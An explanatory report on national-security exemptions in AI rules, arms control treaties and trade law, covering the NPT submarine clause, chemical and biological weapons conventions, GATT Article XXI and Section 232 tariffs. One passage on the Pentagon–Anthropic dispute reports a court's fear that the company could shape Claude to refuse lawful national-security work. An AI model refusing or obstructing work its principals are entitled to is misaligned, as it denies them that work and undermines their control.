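Some governments restrict their own armed forces in areas that general AI rules exclude. The US defence department's directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need.

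In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security systems. It forbade certain uses, such as removing human control from a president's decision to launch or halt a nuclear strike, and required agencies to assess the riskier uses it allowed. The framework showed that a government can write detailed AI rules for its security agencies. But a president can replace such a directive without Congress's approval, and people outside the government have little power to enforce it.

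### When a supplier sets the limits

A company's terms of use can also restrict what its military customers do with its models. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor requests and cut off a customer. It can also train the model to refuse certain tasks. In 2026, a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how well such limits hold up against a government.

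Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations it sought assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Much of this disagreement was about who should set the limits on use. The Pentagon's position left them to the law, and American law has few limits specific to military AI.

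In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation".

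On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. It also puts suppliers in a difficult position, because a company needs control over its model to enforce its terms, and the court accepted that control as a reason to distrust the company.

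The case also concerned a security exception. The department cited urgent national-security grounds for acting at once, and Anthropic objects that it skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

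Whatever the court decides, terms of use are a weak substitute for law, because companies can change their own rules without anyone's permission. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. A government that dislikes one company's terms can also buy from a competitor.

Terms of use are hardest to enforce for models with published weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

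### Are the exemptions justified?

The EU argues that it legally had to exclude national security from the AI Act. Recital 24 relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Critics reply that the EU's highest court reads that provision more narrowly than governments do. Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the Act into line with the court's earlier decisions. The EU's argument also doesn't explain similar exclusions in South Korea and Vietnam, whose parliaments faced no such limit on their powers.

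Any government can cite secrecy to justify these exemptions. A public register of an intelligence service's AI systems would reveal to adversaries what the service can detect and, by omission, what it can't. That is a good reason not to publish one, but a weaker reason to have no outside check. The AI Act already requires police and border agencies to register many high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. A similar arrangement for intelligence services would still carry some risk of leaks, and governments may think the benefit too small to justify it.

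A third defence of these exemptions is that a law binding only one country's armed forces could restrict that country but not its rival. This is a serious argument for weapons, though limits can sometimes help the state that adopts them, since armies have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. The argument is less persuasive for domestic surveillance, because a country gains little against a foreign army by watching its own citizens without a warrant. Security services would answer that foreign spies operate at home too.

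Critics mainly object that the exemptions remove safeguards where mistakes can do the most harm, because the state can detain or kill people based on an AI system's output. Governments answer that constitutions and human rights treaties still apply, and that parliamentary committees still provide oversight. This is true, but most of the rules are older than current AI, and an overseer who checks that a warrant exists may never ask how often the software identifies the wrong person.

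Critics also fear that tools will spread from security work into ordinary policing. Under Recital 24, the Act covers any system that moves into such policing. This is hard to enforce because a regulator that is not allowed to examine the original use will have trouble noticing when it changes.

Critics object that an international agreement that excludes military and intelligence AI leaves out much of what rivals fear in each other. Defenders usually reply that there would be no agreement without the exemptions, and the American signature on the Council of Europe convention gives this some support. But more than two years after the convention opened for signature, no country, including the United States, had ratified it in its own name. Because the convention already excludes security and defence, other obstacles must account for much of the delay.

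## Security exemptions in arms control treaties

The exemptions in AI rules are too new to show what happens to such clauses over time. Arms control treaties have contained comparable exemptions for more than fifty years, and four of these exemptions have histories long enough to trace from drafting to late 2026. They cover submarine fuel, American nuclear sites, police use of chemicals, and defensive research on germs.

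### Fuel for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the accounts and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. But the treaty bans only nuclear explosives and requires safeguards only in "peaceful" activities. A submarine reactor is military but not an explosive, so the treaty neither bans it nor clearly subjects it to inspection.

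Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, says how a state may use this gap. Rockwood (2017), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, sets out the steps:

- The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it breaks no earlier promise to use the material peacefully.
- It confirms that it will not use the material for weapons while inspections are suspended.
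- The state and the agency agree on an arrangement that says, as far as possible, when safeguards stop. They resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.
- Meanwhile the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports.

The agency has no right to classified information and cannot approve or reject the military activity itself. Paragraph 14 is therefore a conditional escape clause. The suspension of safeguards may still be long, because modern American and British submarine reactors run for 25 years or more without refuelling.

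Several industrial countries wanted to keep the option of naval nuclear propulsion when they gave up nuclear weapons. Italy and the Netherlands had considered nuclear submarines, while Germany and Japan developed nuclear propulsion only for civilian ships, according to Philippe (2014). The head of the IAEA proposed that its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, should have to approve each arrangement. The drafters refused, according to *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023). Some argued that since the NPT allowed such uses, no state should be able to block one because it disliked the purpose.

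In 1978 Australia, which then had no plans for nuclear submarines, asked whether the IAEA's Board would at least be told of any arrangement. The agency's director general replied that his staff would have to report it and that the Board would take "the appropriate action", but he did not say what that action might be.

For decades, almost no state needed the clause. A nuclear submarine requires a compact reactor, enriched uranium and a navy that can afford both, and the few states with the technology rarely shared it. Canada came closest to using the clause in the late 1980s, when it planned to send its own uranium to a nuclear-armed country that would enrich it and return it in a finished reactor.

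Canada and the IAEA's staff disagreed about when inspections should stop. Canada suggested withdrawing the uranium from inspection before it left the country, while the staff wanted to wait as long as possible. The drafters of paragraph 14 had agreed that enrichment, transport and storage are not military in themselves, but they left this out of the text. Canada was also considering a direct deal between armed forces that would bypass paragraph 14. To avoid this, the agency decided to offer early withdrawal, though it preferred to wait. Canada then gave up the submarines. The episode suggests that a state can weaken an exemption's conditions by threatening to bypass them, even before any state has used the exemption.

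Three states are now in talks with the IAEA. Brazil began in December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, uses the term "special procedures" instead of "non-application of safeguards" because the two countries regard propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy. Rockwood argues that Brazil still cannot remove material or buildings from inspection just by linking them to the submarine. It first needs an arrangement with the agency. Brazil plans to make its own fuel, so inspectors will also have to track the uranium through its enrichment and fuel plants.

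Australia followed by formally asking for negotiations in March 2023 (IAEA, 2024). Under AUKUS, a pact announced in 2021, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. The project will probably use two tonnes or more of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to at least 93 percent. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such material as enough for a possible bomb, so two tonnes would be enough for more than 70.

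Defenders of AUKUS point out that Australia has promised not to enrich or reprocess uranium and will receive the fuel in sealed reactor units, which would make it very difficult to remove secretly. Critics worry more about which other countries might cite the precedent. Iran, for example, has its own enrichment plants and announced in 2012 that it would start building a nuclear submarine. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes will all exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards.

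South Korea notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It plans to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s, with fuel enriched to below 20 percent (The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026). That is below the level the IAEA treats as directly usable in weapons, so South Korea's fuel would be less of a concern than Australia's.

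The talks have revived the drafters' argument about the Board. On 18 November 2026 China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel. According to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026), the United States answered that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. China has made similar objections to AUKUS. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2026), the three partners accused China of political interference and called claims that they would bypass the Board "categorically false".

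Requiring all members to agree would give each of them the veto that the drafters rejected. But China can reasonably say that the Board must have some role, since the director general promised it one in 1978. The AUKUS partners accept this too. *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian mission in Vienna, commits them to having a finished arrangement sent to the Board for "appropriate action", the same undefined phrase. China also has a strategic reason to object, because the Australian and South Korean submarines would operate near its waters.

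By that June statement, Australia's negotiations had lasted more than three years. Discussions took place in Australia in March 2026, and inspectors had already collected environmental samples at locations related to the programme. No state has completed an arrangement yet. The text of paragraph 14 has not changed, but interest in using it has grown, from one abandoned plan in its first fifty years to three sets of talks in the last five. Mayhew expects the first arrangement to set a precedent for later ones, so its terms may matter more than the wording of the clause.

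### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in secret, partly at a site where they had been inspecting a reactor. IAEA members responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places.

The United States pushed for a strict Additional Protocol on IAEA inspections, although the NPT allows it nuclear weapons and does not oblige it to accept inspections. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, recounts that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft because it would not apply to the United States. Their nuclear companies could therefore have faced costs and risks to trade secrets that American competitors avoided. President Clinton ended the deadlock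 by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as possible. President Johnson had made a similar offer in 1967, which helped persuade Germany and Japan to accept the NPT.

The American protocol, signed in 1998, contains the whole model text and adds a national-security exclusion. The United States may keep inspectors away from activities "with direct national security significance" and from related places and information. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the United States has "sole discretion" over when the exclusion applies, which makes it a self-judging scope exclusion.

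Before ratifying the Additional Protocol, the American government told the IAEA that it would make "full and repeated use" of the national-security exclusion and that nobody could challenge its decisions. It would also refuse environmental sampling at current and former weapons plants, because traces there might reveal how it made its weapons. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of American warheads, assured senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception". But Mark Esper of the defence department said the government could deny access "anytime, anyplace", according to the Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.

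The Senate also made it politically easier to remove a site from inspection, which expands the exclusion, than to add one. Before adding a location to the declaration, the president must certify that doing so will not harm national security, and Congress has 60 days to disapprove. To remove one on security grounds, the president only has to report the removal. Hirsch explains the difference by noting that only additions could put secrets at risk.

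The protocol entered into force in January 2009 (IAEA, *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*), and the exclusion was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026. There is no public count of how often the United States has relied on it, so nobody outside the government can tell whether its use has grown.

The exclusion does little harm to detection. The IAEA inspects other countries to find out whether they are making nuclear weapons, but everyone already knows that the United States has them. Inspections there were rare even before the protocol. Hirsch counts only 18 between 1980 and 2004, although the United States had made more than 250 facilities eligible. Susan Burk, a State Department official, told the Senate that inspections served the "political purpose" of showing American support for the system.

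That support does not appear to have depended on what inspectors could see. The Senate committee credited the American signature with persuading many other states to accept the protocol early. The committee was recommending ratification, so it had reason to emphasise this effect. Still, 39 states had protocols in force by March 2004, almost five years before the United States did, and more than 140 do today.

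The remaining problem is fairness. Brazil had still not signed an additional protocol by 2025 and has long complained that states without nuclear weapons carry most of the treaty's burdens. The other recognised nuclear powers' protocols are more restrictive than the American one. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) found that Russia and China left out the articles on inspectors' access, while Britain and France limited their declarations mainly to work with or for states without nuclear weapons. Russia also reserved the right to refuse where its "national interest" was at risk, which is a broader ground than security.

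### Tear gas and law enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities suit that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The convention forbids using riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare", so police may use tear gas on a crowd even though soldiers may not use it against enemy troops in battle.

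The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas for riot control, and few governments would have signed it otherwise. The American armed forces wanted a broader exemption. They had used tear gas widely in Vietnam, and a 1975 presidential order still allowed it in some defensive military situations, such as rescuing downed aircrew. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to keep that order.

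The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes." It defines riot control agents as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and members must declare which ones they hold. It does not define law enforcement. Some governments thought the clause also covered stronger chemicals that act on the brain, because they read "including" to mean that riot control is only one example. Others thought this reading would let states develop new chemical weapons and call them police equipment.

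In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia considered the operation lawful, and no other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention formally challenged it under the treaty. The lack of challenge made the broader reading of the convention's law-enforcement exemption more plausible, because states' conduct after signing a treaty can affect how lawyers interpret it.

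Australia, Switzerland and the United States were among the countries that campaigned for a narrower reading. In December 2021 the members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using aerosolized chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China voted against. Supporters argued that nobody can control the dose each person breathes in, so such an aerosol cannot be reliably safe.

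A single vote against an amendment would have defeated it. An interpretation needed only a two-thirds majority of those voting, but its opponents can deny that it binds them. The decision also covers only aerosols and does not require states to declare stocks of these chemicals. It still narrowed the exemption, because a repeat of the Moscow operation would be much harder to defend. However, other states might learn of a breach only after police had used the gas.

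The war in Ukraine is testing the distinction between policing and combat. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, found tear gas in samples from the front line in 2024 and 2025 but did not say who had used it. Ukraine and the United States blame Russia, which denies it. The policing exemption does not cover the use of tear gas in combat, which would breach the convention. But every member may lawfully keep tear gas, so finding a stock of it does not show how a state intends to use it.

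### Defensive research on germs

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines, and protective work includes detectors and masks. The negotiators could hardly have banned all germs without stopping medical research, so they made the ban depend on purpose and set no numerical limits on quantity.

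Defensive research can be hard to distinguish from weapons development because defenders want to know what an attacker could do. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how it worked. The US government called the project defensive, but its own lawyers disagreed about whether it was legal. The Biological Weapons Convention separately bans weapons designed to spread germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work. If another country had secretly built the same model, the United States might well have treated it as evidence of a weapons programme.

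Use of the allowance has grown a good deal since then. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, American spending on biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, but the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this. If the FBI was right, both the material and the skill for the attack came from the defensive programme.

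Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987, and these have covered their defensive programmes since 1991. Only around half of members usually submit a declaration, and nobody checks whether the declarations are accurate.

The lack of inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons programme, also makes false accusations hard to settle. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories studied disease for public health. Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments had seen no credible evidence for the charge, but without routine inspections, Ukraine had no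 independent record it could use to rebut it.

A similar problem arises in AI research. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, researchers in drug discovery, reported that they could redirect their model from avoiding toxic compounds to proposing them. Their purpose was to warn a conference about misuse, and they made none of the compounds, but the software would have produced much the same results for someone with a hostile purpose. The study concerns chemical designs rather than weapons, so it shows only that purpose can be as hard to observe in AI research as in a laboratory.

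### Which exemptions did damage

| Exemption | Kind | Who decides | Use by late 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine fuel | Escape clause | The state, through an arrangement with the IAEA | No arrangement yet; three states in talks | Growing interest |
| American nuclear sites | Self-judging scope exclusion | The United States alone | No public count | Text unchanged |
| Law enforcement | Scope exclusion, by purpose | Each state, within the members' interpretation | Tear gas used by police worldwide | Narrowed in 2021 |
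| Protective research on germs | Scope exclusion, by purpose | Each state | Many programmes, some undeclared | Spending much higher since 2001 |

The Biological Weapons Convention's exemption for protective research has probably done the most damage, but its wording is not unusually broad. The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits protective research, such as testing masks and antidotes, but it requires each member to declare laboratories that make the most dangerous chemicals for this purpose, admit inspectors to them and hold no more than one tonne of those chemicals in total. Since the two exemptions are similar, the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification is more likely than its wording to have caused the greater distrust over biological weapons.

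This comparison has limits. A small sample of germs can grow into a large stock, so a cap on quantity would be less effective in the biological convention. Inspection has not made the chemical convention secure. Britain concluded that Russia used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, after international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. The Soviet germ programme clearly violated the biological convention, and the exemption helped to conceal the programme but did not permit it.

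The American exclusion is the broadest of the four, and the United States alone judges when it applies. Yet it has done little to hinder the search for secret weapons programmes, because the excluded sites belong to a state that is allowed to have such weapons. A broad exemption does more damage when it covers the conduct that other members joined the treaty to prevent. An AI agreement that limited American and Chinese military systems but let each country exclude sites at its sole discretion would have this problem.

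Secrecy played a different part in each case. The Moscow theatre deaths were public, so other governments could argue about them and eventually vote, although the vote took 19 years. Members of the biological convention have rarely had comparable facts about one another's defensive research. For submarines, inspectors must verify fuel inside a vessel whose design they may not see. If Australia and the IAEA find a way to confirm that the fuel is still there, the exemption may do little harm to the NPT. If the IAEA accepts Australia's word instead, Iran or any other member with enrichment plants could ask for the same terms.

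## The security exception in trade law from 1947 to 2026

Trade law provides the longest public record of how governments use a security exception. Article XXI of the GATT has not changed since 1947, and governments seldom invoked it for about seventy years. They have invoked it much more often since 2018, and the United States now wants WTO members to agree that no panel may review a claim made under it.

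### What the text allows

Article XXI has three parts. Part (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Part (c) lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter, such as enforcing Security Council sanctions. Most of the disputes concern part (b), which permits any action a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three headings:

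- (i) It relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials they come from.
- (ii) It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- (iii) The government takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

When the WTO began in 1995, its members put nearly identical exceptions into their agreements on services and intellectual property.

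The word "considers" makes the clause at least partly self-judging. Governments have disagreed ever since about whether the word also applies to the three headings. If it does, a government can decide for itself that an emergency exists; otherwise, a panel can review that decision.

American officials wrote most of the text. In 1947 one of them told the other delegations that the Americans had rejected a general exception for security measures because it "would permit anything under the sun". He called the task "a question of a balance", according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. An exception that was too tight would forbid real security measures, and one that was too broad would let countries protect their industries "under the guise of security". The chairman of the meeting added that the only guarantee against abuse was the spirit in which members would interpret the clause.

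### Decades of restraint

The first dispute, in 1949, resembled today's argument over chips. Czechoslovakia, which had come under communist rule the year before, complained that American export licences discriminated against it. The United States said it was restricting goods with military uses. The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Britain's delegate said that every country must be the final judge of its own security, but should take care not to undermine the agreement.

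*The Security Exception In WTO Law* (Voon, 2019) quotes a warning from the record of the same meeting that a country might claim its dependence on foreign supplies endangered its security, and use the clause to shut out foreign goods.

Sweden came close to doing this in 1975. It set import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, arguing that it needed to be able to make its own footwear in a war. Other governments doubted this and pointed to high unemployment in their own countries. In 1977 Sweden decided to end the quotas on leather and plastic shoes.

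In April 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the European Community, Canada and Australia stopped importing Argentine goods. They said they needed nobody's approval. The bans ended about two months later, after the fighting had stopped. At Argentina's urging, the GATT's members then agreed that governments should inform one another of such measures as fully as possible, but they did not settle what the security exception meant.

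The United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985. It agreed to a GATT panel only on terms that barred the panel from examining whether the security exception applied. In its 1986 report, the panel asked how members could prevent excessive use of the clause if only the state invoking it could interpret it. Members never adopted the report. The embargo ended in 1990, after Nicaraguans voted the Sandinista government out.

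In 1987 the GATT's staff, cited by Voon, counted nine cases in which members had discussed measures under headings (ii) and (iii), in addition to Sweden's quotas. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) argues that practice in this period does not support treating the clause as entirely self-judging. The evidence is mixed, because governments rarely accepted review but often explained themselves.

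The Cato Institute attributes the small number of disputes to mutual restraint, since governments preferred not to test a clause they might one day need. Procedure probably mattered too, because before 1995 the losing side could block a panel report, so there was little point in suing a powerful country over its security policy. Prazeres (2020), in *Trade and National Security*, notes that GATT members never adopted a panel report on Article XXI. Under WTO rules, the loser cannot block a report alone, which made a complaint more worthwhile.

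### The test from the Russian transit case

The first WTO ruling on the exception, in April 2019, concerned Russia's restrictions between 2014 and 2018 on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. Russia did not contest Ukraine's account of the facts, but argued that only Russia could judge its own security needs. The United States supported that argument, but Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union and Japan told the panel that it could review the claim.

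The panel decided that it could, and then ruled for Russia. Its reasoning works as a test with four steps:

1. **Does the situation fit one of the headings?** The panel decides this objectively. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military or public-order interests. The government must also have acted during the emergency.
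2. **What security interest is at stake?** The state chooses, but it must describe the interest in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
3. **Could the measure plausibly protect that interest?** The panel checks only that the measure is not so remote from the emergency that the claim is implausible.
4. **Is the measure necessary?** The state alone decides.

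Good faith matters in the second and third steps. A government may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. But it doesn't have to show that the measure works, or that a milder one would fail.

Russia easily met the test. The UN General Assembly had described the situation as involving armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia in response. Russia said very little about its security interests, but the panel accepted this because the situation was so close to war. The panel also considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant. This is a weakness in the test, because a state can help create a crisis and then rely on it.

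### How other panels applied it

In June 2020 a panel ruled on a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia over beoutQ, a pirate service that was rebroadcasting the channels of beIN, a Qatari company. Saudi authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ, and Saudi measures prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, because Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar in 2017. It also accepted the obstacles to hiring lawyers, since they plausibly served the aim of ending contact with Qataris. But the refusal to prosecute pirates failed the third step, because it had no plausible connection to that aim.

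Two American measures failed at the first step in December 2022. One was President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States argued that excess steel production worldwide was weakening an industry its armed forces relied on. In cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, panels found that this was not an emergency in international relations.

The other measure was a 2020 rule requiring labels on goods from Hong Kong to name China as their origin. The United States adopted it after Beijing tightened its control over the city. The panel recognised the tension but found that it was not grave enough for the security exception to apply, partly because the United States continued to cooperate with Hong Kong and China in other areas.

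The United States rejected these rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs in response. It regards the exception as "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel may only record that a government has invoked it. According to the Cato Institute, every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's held this view. The European Union argues that a state invoking the exception must prove that its measure fits one of the headings. Russia has been less consistent. While it was suing the United States over steel, it told the panel in the Ukrainian case that the exception was self-judging.

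### Appeals to a body without members

The United States appealed the December 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had any members. Normally a panel report takes effect when WTO members adopt it, which they do almost automatically. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body has finished. Since the Appellate Body cannot start work, the losing state has no duty to comply, and the winning state cannot get permission to retaliate.

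The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, and the body has had too few members to hear a new case since December 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the seats, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

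Steil and Harding (2024), in *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*, write that Washington blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body to prevent challenges to its security defence. They probably overstate this motive, since the blockade began before the 2018 tariffs and before any WTO ruling on security, and American complaints about the Appellate Body covered many other subjects. Whatever the motive, the blockade protects American security measures from any binding ruling.

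Other countries also use appeals to escape rulings. In 2023, China appealed a panel ruling against the duties it had imposed in response to the American metal tariffs. Saudi Arabia appealed the piracy ruling in 2020, and that dispute ended only after it had reconciled with Qatar. Some WTO members, including China and the EU, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not.

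Panel reports can still be useful in bargaining. In November 2026 China and Türkiye again asked members to postpone adopting a report on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric cars, so they could keep negotiating. A report puts less pressure on the losing side when that side can appeal and doesn't want a settlement.

### The test applied to chip controls

In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about the American export controls on advanced chips. The GATT generally forbids restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, and it requires each member to treat all the others alike. A licence requirement aimed at China probably breaks both rules, so the United States would need to rely on the security exception.

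At step one, claiming an emergency would be difficult. The Hong Kong panel considered serious tension between the two countries and found it insufficient, though the United States could argue that relations have worsened. The heading on military supplies is more promising, because American officials say the chips help China's armed forces develop weapons and AI. But most buyers are commercial companies, and a panel would have to decide whether a sale to a cloud company that also serves the army "indirectly" supplies a military establishment. Voon points out, in discussing Swedish shoes, that a broad reading of that phrase could cover almost anything. The nuclear heading might help with supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, but probably not with most commercial sales.

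**Step two.** Keeping a rival's armed forces from gaining an advantage is a defence interest, so the United States should pass.

On step three, denying the chips could plausibly slow military development. The chips that Nvidia may sell to China under its revenue-sharing deal are a harder case. A payment doesn't make a chip less dangerous, and a panel might treat the payment as a sign of a commercial motive. Washington could answer that it permits only chips it considers less threatening.

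**Step four.** China could not win by showing that the controls are counterproductive (for instance, that they help Huawei), because the United States decides for itself whether they are necessary.

The result would therefore depend mostly on the meaning of "indirectly". The chip controls have a better chance of being upheld than the steel tariffs did, because they are much more closely connected to military use. A ruling that read the exception narrowly could also hurt China, which defends its own export licences for rare earths on security grounds. More than two years after complaining, China had not requested a panel. Even if China won, the United States could appeal and leave the controls in place.

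### Counting the uses

No complete register of Article XXI claims exists, because a government can restrict trade for security reasons without announcing which exception it would invoke in a dispute. The number of disputes is a rough measure. The GATT's staff found about ten episodes in the agreement's first forty years. By late 2018, the American metal tariffs alone had led to 15 WTO complaints, nine against the United States and six by the United States against countries that had retaliated. The increase reflects the response to one policy more than a worldwide trend.

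Steil and Harding use a broader measure. WTO members must notify one another of many proposed technical regulations, such as product standards, and state their purpose. The United States cited national security in 30 of these notifications from 2017 to late 2024. All members together cited it in 95 notifications in 2024, a record. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries submitted 66 of the 95, up from almost none in 2019. The products included cocoa beans, alcoholic drinks and doorframes.

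These numbers are better evidence that governments have become more willing to use the word "security" than that they are breaking more trade rules under that justification. The agreement on technical regulations lists national security as a legitimate purpose, so a government that cites it isn't necessarily invoking Article XXI. The 95 were only about 2 percent of the more than 4,000 notifications of this kind that members submitted in 2024. The American figure averages fewer than four a year, so most of the recent growth came from other countries.

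### Section 232 tariffs

American security tariffs have a longer record. Section 232 of a 1962 domestic trade law lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security. Officials must also consider unemployment and the health of industries, along with military needs. The United States defends its use of Section 232 at the WTO under Article XXI. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) has figures through early September 2026.

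| Period | Investigations | Threat found | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–1994 | 24 | 8 | Oil embargoes and fees; limits on machine tools |
| 1995–2016 | 2 | 1 | No restrictions |
| First Trump term | 7 completed | 6 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium |
| Biden term | 1 | 1 | Supply-chain measures |
| Since January 2025 | 13 begun, 9 concluded | 9 | Tariffs on most of the products |

Officials found a threat in 9 of 26 investigations before 2017 and in 16 of the 17 they have completed since. The increase is so large that it more likely reflects a greater willingness to find threats than a rise in the danger from trade.

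A finding does not always lead to a tariff. In his first term, President Trump took no action on titanium imports, though he agreed that they were a threat. The recent investigations of critical minerals and aircraft led to talks instead of immediate tariffs. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that investigations of wind turbines and robotics had also ended with mandates to negotiate. But a president can act on a finding years later. The Commerce Department reported on cars in February 2019, and the administration withheld the report even after Congress passed a law requiring its publication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations*. The tariffs on cars came six years after the report, in Trump's second term.

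By mid-September 2026, Section 232 tariffs covered ten groups of products, from steel and cars to computer chips and drones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. The steel and aluminium tariffs are the oldest, at more than eight years. Most of the others date from 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to tell how long they will last. The government has not fully lifted any of the ten.

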